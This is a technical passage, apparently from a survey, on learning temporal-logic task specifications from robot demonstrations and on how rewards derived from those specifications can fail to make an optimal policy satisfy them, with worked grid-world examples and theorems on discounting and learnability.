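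Kasenberg and Scheutz therefore compare the demonstrations with random behaviour. They define a run's penalty as the number of time steps one would have to delete for the formula to hold, with later steps counting for less. A good formula has a low penalty on the demonstrations and a high penalty on random behaviour. The formula "true" has zero penalty on both, so this comparison does not favour it. A second objective favours shorter formulas.

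### Bayesian specification inference

A Bayesian method gives each formula a prior probability, multiplies it by the likelihood of the demonstrations under that formula, and ranks the formulas by the product. Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, restricted the candidates to formulas that join three kinds of clause with "and":

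- G τ: the constraint τ always holds;
- π ⇒ F ω: if the condition π holds, the robot eventually completes the subtask ω;
- π₁ ⇒ (¬ω₂ U ω₁): if the condition π₁ holds, the robot doesn't complete ω₂ before ω₁.

The propositions are known in advance, so the task is to find which clauses belong in the formula. The prior includes each possible constraint and each subtask with probability 0.8. A small random program orders the subtasks as a single sequence, several independent sequences, or a set of trees in which each subtask precedes those below it.

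A formula with N clauses has 2ᴺ combinations of true and false clauses. If all were equally likely, a demonstration would satisfy every clause by chance with probability 1/2ᴺ. Shah and colleagues therefore make the likelihood of a demonstration proportional to 2ᴺ if it satisfies the formula, and very small if it doesn't. They set this small value so that one violating demonstration cancels the evidence of four satisfying ones.

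For the three rooms, "true" has no clauses, "A, then B" has two, and the candidate with C has three. Over three recordings, their likelihoods are in the ratio 1 : 64 : 512. The method correctly rejects "true" but favors the candidate with the needless visit to C. The prior also favors this candidate, because it includes a subtask four times as often as it leaves one out. Only another recording, such as A B A, would correct this.

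Shah and colleagues first tested the method on simulated robots that visited numbered points and avoided threats. When a robot had to visit five points, three of them in a fixed order, ten or more demonstrations were enough to put the true formula among the five most probable candidates. In a simpler scenario, they also tried a likelihood that ignores the number of clauses. It favoured simple formulas that every demonstration satisfied and that conveyed little about the task. Inference took about 10 minutes for 5 demonstrations and 90 minutes for 50.

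They then recorded 71 demonstrations of people setting a dinner table with some or all of eight pieces. People had to keep their wrists away from a centrepiece and place the dinner plate, small plate and bowl in that order. An extended account, *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2021), reports that with the prior based on independent sequences, the true formula was always among the top five candidates. With the prior based on trees, which favours longer sequences, the most probable formula after all 71 demonstrations included an extra rule that the fork must be placed before the spoon. People had followed this order in all but four demonstrations.

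Shah and colleagues consider such extra rules harmless because they restrict the robot without making it do anything wrong. That is reasonable for a robot that only has to set the table, but less so if engineers use the formula for verification, because the four correct demonstrations that didn't follow this order would count as violations.

The extended version can also learn from demonstrations labelled as failures. A candidate formula that accepts a failed run loses nearly all its probability. But a failure hardly helps to choose among the candidates that reject it. A formula with ten clauses can be violated in 1,023 ways, so one would expect a run to fail it by chance.

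### Comparing the demonstrator with chance

Counting clauses assumes that each one has a 1/2 chance of being satisfied at random, regardless of the environment. If the robot can't open the door to room D, every run satisfies the clause G ¬D, yet each demonstration still doubles the likelihood of a formula that includes it. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues' method avoids this by calculating how often random actions would satisfy the formula in the given environment.

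Let r be the probability that random actions satisfy φ, and a the share of the n demonstrations that do. By the principle of maximum entropy, the method assumes nothing about the demonstrator except this success rate. The probability of a recorded run is then its probability under random actions, multiplied by a/r if it satisfies φ and by (1 − a)/(1 − r) if it doesn't. Multiplying these factors over all the demonstrations gives the score of the formula:

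score(φ) = exp(n · [a ln(a/r) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − r))]), or 0 if a < r.

The expression in square brackets measures how far the demonstrator's success rate is from chance. If every demonstration satisfies φ, the score is (1/r)ⁿ. Adding a clause such as G ¬D does not change r, so it does not raise the score.

In the three rooms, random movement satisfies "A, then B" in 6 of 27 runs, so r = 0.222 and three recordings give a score of (1/r)³ = 4.5³ = 91. The next two columns compare this score with the clause-counting likelihood, and the last column shows the effect of adding a fourth recording, A B A, which satisfies "A, then B" but does not include C.

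| Candidate | Clause counting, 3 recordings | Comparison with chance, 3 recordings | Comparison with chance, 4 recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A, then B | 64 | 91 | 410 |
| A, then B, and C | 512 | 729 | 86 |

With three recordings, this method also chooses the candidate with C. The fourth recording lowers that candidate's success rate to 75% and puts "A, then B" ahead. The candidate with C remains possible because the model allows for demonstrators who sometimes fail.

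Computing r is hard in general, so the search should do it as rarely as possible. If the same demonstrations satisfy two formulas and one formula implies the other, the stricter one has the smaller r and therefore the higher score, so the algorithm can skip the looser one. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues tested this on the grid with lava and water. The robot already had the formula for charging and avoiding lava, and had to infer the rest from five demonstrations. The algorithm computed r for 172 of 930 candidates, took 95 seconds and returned exactly the missing rule, "do not charge while wet".

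A stricter formula always scores better if it fits the demonstrations, so the best-scoring formula could be one that just lists the recorded runs. This didn't happen on the grid because the grammar acted as a prior: it was small and produced only short formulas, including all 930 candidates.

### DISS: looking for surprising moments

The 2017 score is also flawed in random environments because it assigns probability to whole runs. Successful runs become more probable even where they succeeded by luck, as if the demonstrator could control chance events. *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (2019) replaced the score with a model in which the demonstrator chooses actions without knowing the outcomes of later chance events.

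Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Demonstration Informed Specification Search*, or DISS, combined this model with an explicit preference for simple tasks. DISS looks for the automaton φ with the lowest value of

U(φ) = size(φ) + θ · h(φ).

Here size(φ) is the length of a binary description of the automaton, and θ sets the weight of the second term. The surprise h(φ) is the negative natural log of the probability that someone trying to satisfy φ would have produced the demonstrations. As in the method of Wen and colleagues, the demonstrator follows a softmax policy. The reward depends only on whether the complete run satisfies φ.

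A nearly perfect demonstrator of "A, then B" chooses among six runs, so each recording has a surprise of about ln 6 = 1.8. If C is also required, there are only three runs, and the surprise is ln 3 = 1.1. Over three recordings, requiring C lowers the total surprise by about 2.1. But the automaton then needs extra states and transitions to track whether the robot has been to C, and describing them adds more than 2.1. With θ = 1, three recordings are therefore enough to select the intended formula. A habit can still be mistaken for a requirement if there are many recordings, since thirty that all pass through C would lower the total surprise by about 21.

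The difficulty is to find φ, because there are infinitely many automata and no gradient leads from one to the next. DISS turns the problem into a series of easier ones, in which the examples have labels. In the lava grid, the wind pushes the robot down on one move in 32. One demonstration slips onto a water tile, goes to a drying tile and then heads for the charger. The search could run as follows:

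1. The current candidate is "avoid lava and reach the charger".
2. A planner computes how a demonstrator with this task would act. It gives a fairly high probability to walking straight from the water to the charger, so the detour to the drying tile is surprising.
3. DISS takes a run that goes straight to the charger and conjectures that it is a failure.
4. A solver lists the smallest automata that agree with all the labels so far, and DISS draws one of them as the next candidate, preferring small ones.

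The conjectured label may be wrong. DISS therefore uses simulated annealing and returns every ten iterations to one of the best candidates so far.

In one experiment, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues gave DISS two complete demonstrations and no other knowledge of the task. In another, they gave it a single unfinished demonstration and the rules about lava and charging. Both times it learned that a wet robot must dry before charging, and in the second it found a probable automaton in fewer than six iterations. It also beat two alternatives, one that went through automata in order of size and one that chose the moment to relabel at random. They compared the methods on a single small grid, and two simplifications, removing blank tiles and merging repeated colours, helped all of them.

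The learned automata still differed from the true one, partly on continuations that the grid and the 15-step planning horizon made indistinguishable. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues regard this as a basic limit of demonstrations, because if two tasks lead to nearly the same behaviour in a workspace, only prior knowledge or other information can separate them. This matters when an engineer uses the inferred formula to check a policy trained on the same recordings, since both may lack the same rule. For example, both may lack a rule about lava if the workspace contained none.

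One could also ask the demonstrator about runs on which the leading candidates disagree. In the three rooms, the answer to "Would A B A be acceptable?" would distinguish "A, then B" from the candidate that requires C. Asking about A C B would not help, because every candidate accepts that run. *L*LM* (2024) also uses a second source of information, a natural-language oracle, to help learn an automaton, and it incorporates the demonstrations with DISS.

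### What an efficient demonstrator avoids

People who demonstrate a task usually avoid unnecessary effort, so a detour indicates a rule. On the six-by-six grid, visiting corner A before B takes ten moves, two more than the direct route. A demonstrator trying to save moves would make the extra two only if A were required.

Chou and colleagues apply this idea to continuous movements. They assume that the demonstrator minimises an objective, such as path length, while satisfying an unknown formula. At a local optimum, any small change that would lower the objective must break a constraint. If a recorded path bends where a straighter one would have been shorter, the boundary of some region must touch it there. The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, the standard equations for a constrained optimum, express this at every time step. Solving them for all the demonstrations at once gives the possible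 shapes of the regions that the propositions refer to, so nobody has to supply them in advance.

Inferring the logical structure requires a broader comparison. For each candidate formula, the algorithm looks for a lower-cost trajectory that also satisfies it. If one exists, an efficient demonstrator trying to satisfy that formula would have taken it, so the algorithm rejects the candidate. Every trajectory satisfies the formula "True", so the algorithm rejects it once a demonstration has a higher cost than some other trajectory. Chou and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, their method returns the shortest formula consistent with the demonstrations, if one exists. The method also allows for demonstrations that are only approximately optimal and for a cost function that is partly unknown. They tested it on a seven-joint arm and a quadrotor.

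The shortest formula consistent with the demonstrations may not be the intended one, because demonstrations provide evidence of a rule only where following it takes extra effort. On the grid, the yellow path avoids the red cells but is as short as the green path through them, so it is no evidence that red cells are forbidden.

### ILCL: producing the missing failures

Cho, Jang and Park (2025), in *ILCL*, let the robot produce the unsuccessful examples itself. They assume that the reward for the main task is known, for example for getting close to a goal, and that the demonstrators also followed an unknown temporal constraint. Two algorithms then take turns:

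- A genetic algorithm looks for a formula that every demonstration satisfies and that as many runs as possible from the robot's earlier policies violate.
- A reinforcement-learning algorithm trains a new policy to collect as much task reward as it can while satisfying that formula. The runs of this policy go into the pool for the next round.

If the robot earns a high reward by driving through a region that every demonstrator avoided, the next formula will tend to forbid entering that region. The formula "True" scores zero because no run violates it. The genetic algorithm represents each formula as a tree of operators. It swaps and mutates branches, fits the numerical thresholds and penalises large trees. It needs no template of the kind Shah and colleagues used.

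In one navigation task, the rule was to stay more than 0.2 from red regions at all times and more than 0.25 from blue ones until reaching green. From 20 demonstrations, ILCL learned distances of 0.205 and 0.267, but its formula put the red constraint inside the "until", as (G far_from_red ∧ far_from_blue) U green. An "until" formula is satisfied as soon as its right-hand side is true, so a robot that starts in the green region satisfies the learned formula even if it later drives into red. A person can find this mistake by reading the formula, but would struggle to find it in a neural network that had learned the same constraint.

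Cho and colleagues measured how much these mistakes matter by taking 1,000 runs that fully satisfied the learned formula and checking them against the true one. In their four examples, 1.3%, 18.5%, 0% and 11.2% of the runs violated it. The 18.5% came from a task of visiting red, green and blue regions in that order.

Trained policies did worse, because they didn't always satisfy even the learned formula. In the hardest task, a gripper had to insert a thin peg into a shallow hole while keeping it in contact. When Cho and colleagues applied a constraint learned on holes tilted by at most 10° to holes tilted by 45° or 90°, 63.3% of the runs violated the true rule, though the violations were small on average. They attribute this rate partly to the training method, which softens the constraint in favour of reward, and partly to the strict measure, which counts a whole run as a violation if it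 breaks the rule at one time step. The methods they compared against had violation rates above 85.9% in new environments, except for one method on a surface-wiping task. A real Franka arm also used the learned constraint to insert pegs into holes tilted by 90°, 60° and −25°, after about four hours of training per experiment.

### Video2STL: formulas from a video

A robot can't copy the joint movements in a video of a human hand, but it can try to bring about the same events in the same order. *Video2STL* (Atasever, Azbijari and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model to extract this order from the video and takes the formula's numerical parameters from runs of the robot.

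The model first lists the events in the video and how they are ordered, using a fixed vocabulary with predicates such as Near, Grasped, AtGoal and Static. If it needs a concept that the vocabulary lacks, it has to report this and may not invent a predicate. In a second query, it receives only the list of events and writes a set of STL formulas. One of the seven for pushing a cube is

F_[0,H] (TowardGoal ∧ F_[0,h₁] (AtGoal ∧ F_[0,h₂] Static)),

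which means that the cube moves towards the goal, then reaches it and then comes to rest, each within a time limit. The model may not fill in H, h₁ or h₂, or decide how close to the goal counts as "at" it.

These numbers come from successful runs of the robot. Atasever and colleagues use 70% of the runs to set the thresholds. For example, if the error in the cube's position was below 19 millimetres in 95% of the relevant measurements, AtGoal would mean "within 19 millimetres". They don't use the largest observed error as the threshold because one unusual run would then determine it. They set the time limits from the observed delays in the same way.

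The other 30% of the runs serve as a filter. A formula passes if the 10th percentile of its robustness on these runs is at least zero, so roughly nine in ten runs satisfy it. All seven formulas for the cube passed. But these runs are all successes, so the filter can reject only formulas that are too strict. A formula that is too weak, even one that is always true, would pass.

The method also needs successful robot runs before it can train the robot. These runs don't have to show the policy which actions to take, but somebody must already have a way to get the robot to do the task.

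### Turning the formulas into a reward

The algorithm builds a two-part reward from the surviving formulas. One part measures how the robot is doing at the moment, using the formulas that cover only a short time. At every step, the algorithm computes their robustness over the most recent segment of the run, rescales it to lie between −1 and 1, and takes the average.

Robustness uses minimums and maximums, which depend on only one value at a time, so Atasever and colleagues replace them with smooth weighted averages. A standard exponentially weighted average can be positive even when a requirement has failed. For example, it gives about 0.17 for scores of −0.1 and 1. Their version averages only the negative scores if there are any, which gives −0.1 here and preserves the sign.

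The algorithm treats a long formula differently, because its robustness may provide little information until the task is nearly over. It splits the formula into K stages and gives a reward of 1/K when the robot reaches a new stage in the right order and in time. In the cube formula, moving towards the goal, reaching it and coming to rest would each bring a reward of one third. Each stage is rewarded only once, so the robot gains no extra reward by moving back and forth between the first two.

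Atasever and colleagues compared the method with the benchmark's hand-written reward and with Text2Reward, in which a language model writes the reward as program code. All three used the same reinforcement-learning algorithm and training budget. "Success-once" is the share of test episodes in which the robot met the benchmark's success condition at any point, and "success-at-end" is the share in which it met the condition when the episode ended.

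| Simulated task | Video2STL, once / at end | Benchmark's reward, once / at end |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing a cube | 95% / 93% | 100% / 84% |
| Stacking cubes | 98% / 95% | 73% / 52% |
| Placing a sphere | 91% / 75% | 55% / 55% |
| Standing a peg upright | 59% / 5% | 98% / 47% |
| Average | 85.8% / 67.0% | 81.5% / 59.5% |

The benchmark's figures for the pushing task can be calculated from its average and its other three results. Text2Reward averaged 65.0% and 42.3%. It matched Video2STL on stacking but didn't learn to place the sphere.

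The results are more mixed than the averages show. On the peg task, Video2STL trailed the benchmark's reward by 39 points on success-once and 42 on success-at-end. With that task excluded, it would lead by about 19 and 24 points.

Atasever and colleagues also trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk at speeds from 0.3 to 2.1 metres per second. The Video2STL policies kept to the commanded speed in every test, while the policy with the hand-written reward almost always failed at the two highest speeds. Text2Reward also succeeded in every test, and at 0.3 metres per second it used about a third as much energy as Video2STL to cover the same distance. Video2STL's vocabulary for walking has predicates for leg contact, leg movement and trunk stability but none for energy, so its formulas couldn't include a requirement to save energy.

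### The peg that fell over

Part of the poor result on the peg comes from the formula defining success more strictly than the benchmark does. The benchmark only requires the peg to be upright near the table, even if the gripper is still holding it. The demonstrator in the video let go of the peg, so the formula also required the robot to release it and the peg to stay still. That task is harder, and arguably closer to what someone who wants a peg stood up would mean.

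The robot learned to lift the peg upright in 59% of episodes, but it often released the peg before it had settled, and the peg was standing at the end in only 5%. Atasever and colleagues traced this to the threshold they had fitted for "upright", which allowed a tilt of up to 15.9°, although the peg tips over at 11.8°.

A free-standing peg falls when its centre of mass passes beyond the edge of its base. This peg is 4.8 times as tall as it is wide, so it tips at 11.8°. If the robot releases it at 14°, the proposition "upright" is true with a margin of 1.9°, but the peg falls. The gripper can hold the peg at a greater angle than 11.8° without it falling, so the tolerance is dangerous only at release.

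Neither of the steps that use robot data protects against this. The quantile describes how much the peg leaned in successful runs, which is unrelated to the angle at which it falls. The filter doesn't help either, because a looser threshold makes the formula easier to satisfy. The vision-language model had extracted a sensible order of events, and an engineer who knew the peg's shape could have corrected the formula by changing 15.9° to a value below 11.8°.

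## Whether maximising the reward satisfies the formula

The peg fell because the formula contained a wrong threshold. A robot can also fail when the formula is right, if the reward derived from it leads somewhere else. Between "this robot maximises its reward" and "this robot satisfies its formula" lie three separate claims:

- **Ranking:** every run that satisfies the formula earns more than every run that violates it.
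- **Optimality:** a policy that earns the most reward on average satisfies the formula or, where chance rules out certainty, satisfies it with the highest achievable probability.
- **Training:** the policy that the robot actually learns is close enough to optimal for this to carry over.

A specification-consistent reward is one for which the optimality claim holds. Neither of the other two claims implies it.

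### When a violation pays

In the grid experiments of Puranic and colleagues, the weights on the robustness scores are 0.665 for avoiding obstacles, the hard requirement, 0.245 for reaching the goal and 0.090 for reaching it fast. They state that good demonstrations always receive higher rewards than bad ones. Four possible runs, with all scores between −1 and 1, contradict this:

| Run | Avoid obstacles | Reach the goal | Be fast | Total |
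|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clips an obstacle on a quick route | −0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0.202 |
| Meets every requirement narrowly | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.100 |
| Crashes as badly as possible, then arrives | −1 | 1 | 1 | −0.330 |
| Stays safe but never arrives | 0 | −1 | −1 | −0.335 |

The run that clips an obstacle earns twice as much reward as the one that meets every requirement. Even the worst possible crash scores slightly higher than staying safe but making no progress.

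Puranic and colleagues suggest bounding the scores, for example with tanh, which maps any number to between −1 and 1. This stops a requirement measured in large units from dominating the total, but the scores in the table are already within that range. Applying tanh to them lowers the total for the run that clips the obstacle only to 0.124, which is still above the careful run's total.

Replacing the score of the hard requirement with its sign, 1 if the run satisfies it and −1 if not, helps more. The total for the run that clips the obstacle then falls to −0.330, and the total for the careful run rises to 0.699. This ranks every safe run above every unsafe one only if the hard requirement has more than half of the total weight. Here it has 0.665. With three soft requirements that each depend only on the hard one, its weight would be 0.475, and an unsafe run could again score higher than a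 safe one that achieves nothing.

The sign also doesn't show how close the robot came to an obstacle, so the robot learns about a wall only by hitting it. Adalat and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, try to keep graded feedback without rewarding violations. Their monitors give a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, according to how well the run satisfies the formula so far. Once the run violates a safety formula, every later reward is fixed at zero or at a negative constant. But the robot keeps the reward it received before the violation. If later rewards are fixed at zero, a reckless robot that receives 0.8 per step for 90 steps and then crashes ends with 72, while a careful one that receives 0.7 for all 100 steps ends with 70. Fixing the last ten rewards at −1 instead would lower the reckless robot's total to 62, so the size of the constant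 can determine which robot scores higher.

Puranic and colleagues end the episode when the robot violates the formula, which has the same effect as fixing later rewards at zero. This deters violations when the robot still has rewards to gain. But if the reward is −1 per step until the robot reaches a goal 20 steps away, crashing on the third step gives a total of −3, while reaching the goal gives −20, so maximising the reward favours crashing.

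Two other remedies avoid adding up the requirements. A lexicographic order compares runs on the hard requirement first and uses the soft ones only to break ties. With a constraint, the robot maximises the soft score among policies whose probability of violating the hard requirement stays below a limit, such as 1%. The lexicographic order can make a robot too cautious when outcomes are random, because it would give up any amount of speed to reduce the risk of a collision from 0.0010% to 0.0009%. A constraint lets the engineer choose the acceptable risk, but the training algorithm has to enforce that limit. Cho and colleagues attributed some of the violations in their experiments to an algorithm that traded their learned constraint against reward.

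### Potential shaping and the robustness of partial runs

Puranic and colleagues liken the robustness scores that they add to the reward during training to potential shaping, which would leave the optimal policies unchanged. Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward at each step, and these terms cancel in pairs over a whole episode. If Φ is zero once the episode ends, only −Φ(start) remains, which is the same for every policy.

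The robustness of a partial run depends on its history, but one could include the lowest score so far in the state and use that score as Φ. The correct term to add to the reward would then be γ times the new robustness, minus the old robustness. The pseudocode adds only the new robustness, so the added terms do not cancel from one step to the next.

An example reward on the six-by-six grid is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, with γ = 0.99, the value used in the experiments. Along the yellow path, the robustness for avoiding red cells is 1 at every step.

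| Behaviour | Goal reward only | With robustness added | With correct shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the yellow path | 0.93 | 8.66 | −0.07 |
| Pace between the first two cells forever | 0 | 100 | −1 |

The episode ends at the goal, so a robot that arrives receives no further reward. With the raw robustness added, pacing yields more than ten times as much reward as arriving. With correct shaping, both totals fall by exactly 1 and the yellow path remains better.

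The incentive to pace disappears on maps where every route soon passes right beside an obstacle, because the lowest score so far then drops to 0 and stays there. But the inferred rewards for the six-by-six grid encourage pacing even without the addition. The last two cells before the goal are worth 1.42 and 1.62, while the goal is worth 1.82 and ends the episode. A robot that steps back and forth between those two cells twice earns more than it would by entering the goal, and it can repeat this indefinitely, so an optimal policy never reaches the goal. The robots that Puranic and colleagues trained did reach their goals. Normalising the rewards may have removed the incentive, or training may have stopped before the robots learned to pace.

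Correct shaping would not have made the robot safer either, because it preserves the optimal policies of the original reward. If the original reward makes the green path through red cells optimal, that path stays optimal after shaping. A reward term added to keep the robot out of red cells that no demonstrator entered has to change the optimal policy in such cases, so it can't be potential-based shaping.

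The added score also makes the reward non-Markovian, so the same move can bring different rewards depending on earlier steps that the Q-learning table doesn't record. Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026) raise this problem in *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* for formulas that cover a whole episode. They add that the robustness of a partial run is weak evidence of whether such a formula will hold at the end. They prefer formulas with short horizons, computed over a sliding window, and include the scores in what the robot observes. However, their total reward is a weighted sum, so under some weights a violation can still increase it.

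### Good ranking, bad policy

Even if every run that satisfies the formula earns more than every run that violates it, maximising the reward can produce a policy that sometimes violates the formula. When chance affects the outcome, the same policy produces different runs, and training maximises their average reward. For example, one policy might always satisfy the formula with a robustness of 0.1, while another satisfies it with a robustness of 2 in nine runs out of ten and violates it with −1 in the tenth. The averages are 0.1 and 1.7, so a robot that maximises expected robustness will choose the second policy.

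Maximising a reward derived from an automaton can also favour a policy that is less likely to satisfy the formula. For a task that never ends, such as visiting two offices forever, a natural reward is 1 for each accepting transition of the automaton. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) compares two policies. The first is certain to make an accepting transition every ten steps. The second makes one at every step in half of its runs and never in the other half. The first averages a reward of 0.1 per step and the second 0.5. But the formula only requires accepting transitions to keep happening, so the first policy satisfies it with probability 1 and the second with probability 0.5.

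An earlier method by Sadigh and colleagues used deterministic Rabin automata, which can express every LTL formula. A Rabin automaton has a list of pairs (B, G) of sets of transitions. It accepts a run if, for at least one pair, transitions in B eventually stop occurring and transitions in G keep occurring. Sadigh and colleagues built one reward per pair, with a penalty for transitions in B and a bonus for those in G. They claimed that if some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, then for some pair and a large enough penalty, every optimal policy also does.

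Hahn and colleagues disproved this with an example of four cells in a square. The robot starts in one corner and must eventually settle in one of the two neighbouring cells without entering the opposite corner. The action "rest" keeps it where it is. The action "go" moves it to the other cell in its row with probability p, or to the other cell in its column with probability 1 − p. The solution is to go once and then rest, because the robot may settle in either neighbouring cell.

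Each of the two acceptable cells, however, has its own Rabin pair and therefore its own reward. A robot trained on the reward for the neighbour in its row treats the other one as the wrong place. If it lands there, it goes again and may end up in the forbidden corner. Its probability of success x satisfies

x = p + (1 − p)² x, so x = 1/(2 − p).

For p = ½, that probability of success is two thirds. The reward for the other neighbour gives 1/(1 + p), which is also two thirds. With either reward, the robot therefore fails a third of the time on a task it could always complete.

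### Limit-deterministic automata

Hahn and colleagues avoid committing to a pair in advance by using a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton. This automaton has only one nondeterministic choice, which comes before its first accepting transition, and the robot makes that choice as part of its policy. In the four cells, the robot can wait to see where it has landed before committing to stay there.

They also changed the reward so that frequency no longer matters. After each accepting transition, the run continues with probability ζ and otherwise moves to a final state. Only reaching this state earns a reward. The probability of having reached it after k accepting transitions is 1 − ζᵏ, which approaches 1 if accepting transitions keep occurring, whether at every step or every tenth step. The certain policy from the earlier comparison therefore scores 1 and the gamble scores 0.5, which agrees with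 the formula.

Some credit still goes to the wrong runs. With ζ = 0.99, a run that makes 20 accepting transitions and then settles into failure has an 18% chance of collecting the reward. Hahn and colleagues prove that the optimal policies are also optimal for the formula if ζ is close enough to 1. It suffices that

(1 − ζ) · f < δ,

where f is the largest expected number of accepting transitions before a run settles, over all policies that depend only on the current product state, and δ is the gap in success probability between the best of these policies and the next best. With f = 20 and δ = 0.01, ζ would have to exceed 0.9995. Both numbers depend on the transition probabilities, which a robot that learns by trial and error doesn't know. If some policy can satisfy the formula with probability 1, any ζ between 0 and 1 will do.

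In tests on 21 small models, the largest with 122 states, the learned success probabilities agreed with those from a model checker. One deliberately misleading model offers two chains of states, one that is full of accepting transitions but ends in failure, and one that has no accepting transitions but ends in success. In theory every ζ works here, but with low values Q-learning rated the two chains equally good and chose between them at random. Its estimate for the failing chain reached the true value of zero only at ζ = 0.9999, where one accepting transition in 10,000 leads to the reward.

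### What discounting can't express

Most reinforcement-learning algorithms use discounted rewards, and discounting creates another conflict between maximising the reward and satisfying the formula. *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example, adapted here to a robot that must eventually get upstairs. The robot can take a ramp, which gets it upstairs at once half of the time and otherwise leaves it stuck forever, or it can wait for a lift that arrives with probability ε at each step. Since the lift comes sooner or later, waiting satisfies "eventually upstairs" with probability 1.

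Let the reward be 1 for every step spent upstairs. The expected totals are

ramp: γ / (2(1 − γ)),

lift: εγ² / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ + γε)).

With γ = 0.99, the ramp is worth 49.5. A lift with ε = 0.1 is worth 89.9, so the robot waits for it. A lift with ε = 0.001 is worth only 8.9, so the robot takes the ramp and gets stuck half the time. The optimal choice changes at ε = (1 − γ)/γ, or about 1%. Raising γ to 0.9999 lowers this threshold to about 0.01%, but for every γ below 1 there is a lift slow enough to make the ramp optimal.

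Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) prove in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* that when the transition probabilities are unknown, no single discounted reward is correct for all possible probabilities, even for the simple formula "eventually b". The proof also covers rewards that depend on the whole history, so making the reward non-Markovian doesn't help. The same holds for "always" formulas.

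One could replace the discounted sum with the long-run average reward per step. Waiting for the lift then scores 1 and taking the ramp scores 0.5, whatever ε is. Alur and colleagues show that average rewards work for every "eventually" and every "always" formula, but not for "b infinitely often" if the reward depends only on the sequence of propositions. A policy that visits b once every million steps satisfies that formula, but its average reward is almost the same as that of a policy that never visits b. They left open whether a reward tailored to the particular states and actions could work. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) also uses average rewards, on the grounds that they suit tasks that never reset.

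These theorems rule out a reward chosen without knowledge of the environment. A designer who knows the transition probabilities can calculate a suitable ζ or γ. Wen and colleagues knew the transition probabilities of their grid, so they could compute the probability of satisfying the formula directly and include it in the objective.

### Learning from a finite number of trials

Even if every optimal policy for a reward satisfies the formula, a robot finds only an approximately optimal policy. The usual standard for learning algorithms is "probably approximately correct" (PAC), which requires that after N steps of experience, the learned policy's value is within ε of the best achievable with probability at least 1 − δ. N may depend on ε, δ and the number of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities, because otherwise the robot would not know when to stop. Algorithms with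 this guarantee exist for discounted rewards.

*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that an LTL formula has such an algorithm only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to tell whether a run satisfies it. "True now and at the next step" meets this condition, but "eventually reach the goal", "always stay up" and "eventually stay up forever" don't. Alur and colleagues independently proved a weaker version, for "always" and "eventually" formulas.

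An example with two buttons beside a closed door illustrates the reasoning. Each press of one button opens the door with probability p, and each press of the other locks it forever with the same probability. Otherwise nothing happens. The robot has to open the door eventually but doesn't know which button is which. Repeatedly pressing the right button succeeds with probability 1, and repeatedly pressing the wrong one succeeds with probability 0. The robot learns nothing about which is which until the door opens or locks, and the chance of either happening within N presses is at most 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. With a million presses and p equal to one in a billion, that chance is at most about 0.1%. For any N that an algorithm sets in advance, some p is small enough that the robot will probably still not know which button opens the door.

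This limit applies to every algorithm that learns from interaction alone, whether or not it uses rewards. It doesn't apply to discounted rewards because they are robust, meaning that a slight change in the probabilities changes a policy's value only slightly. With γ = 0.99, a reward a thousand steps away counts for less than 0.005% of its original value, so an algorithm can ignore it. Formulas without a deadline aren't robust, since making p slightly greater than zero changes a button's success from impossible to certain. Alur and colleagues use this difference to prove that translating "always b" into a discounted reward can't in general guarantee that a policy nearly optimal for the reward is also nearly optimal for the formula. Their result covers any translation in which each step of the new problem uses at most one step of the old.

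A recorded demonstration of the door opening can show the robot which button to press when trial and error doesn't. Successful demonstrations are much less informative for a formula such as G ¬collision, because a collision that happens once in a million runs will almost certainly not appear in twenty.

These are all worst-case results, so they don't predict that a particular robot will fail. They matter less when engineers know something about the environment. Jothimurugan and colleagues list several assumptions that restore PAC guarantees, including a lower limit on all non-zero transition probabilities. For example, if a working button opens or locks the door at least 1% of the time, the chance that it does nothing in 459 presses is less than 1%.

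### Discounted logic and deadlines

One way to reconcile LTL with discounted rewards is to change the logic. Discounted LTL gives early events more weight than late ones, and according to Jothimurugan and colleagues it translates directly into discounted rewards. However, the formula no longer has its original meaning. Discounting suits a delivery, which can reasonably count for less the later it arrives, but it suits a collision less well, because a collision does the same damage in the tenth minute as in the first. Jothimurugan and colleagues also mention eventual discounting, a proposal designed to keep the optimal behaviours of the original formula.

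A deadline is the simpler solution for most robot tasks. If the formula concerns only the first H steps, the reward can be 1 after step H if the run satisfies the formula and 0 otherwise. Every satisfying run then gets a higher reward than every violating one. The expected reward is the probability of satisfying the formula, multiplied by a discount that is the same for all runs, so a policy that maximises the expected reward also maximises that probability. Without discounting, a policy whose expected reward is 0.01 below the maximum also has a probability of satisfying the formula exactly 0.01 below the maximum. The robot needs the product MDP and a step counter, but not the transition probabilities.

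Tasks without a natural end have to be given a time limit. "Visit both offices forever" could become "visit each office at least once every ten minutes during an eight-hour shift". A guarantee for one shift doesn't extend to the next, but few robots run for longer than a shift without a reset.

A single reward at the end, however, gives the robot little to learn from. On the six-by-six grid, 18 of the 70 shortest routes to the goal avoid the red cells. A robot that chooses among four directions at random would follow one of these 18 in its first eight moves about once in 3,600 episodes. Puranic and colleagues trained for 3,000 to 10,000 episodes on their grids, so with this reward and purely random exploration, some of their robots might never have had a successful episode. For this reason, designers turn to robustness scores and other frequent rewards, but they give up the simple guarantee.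 Potential shaping can help because it can reward progress towards the goal without changing the optimal policy.

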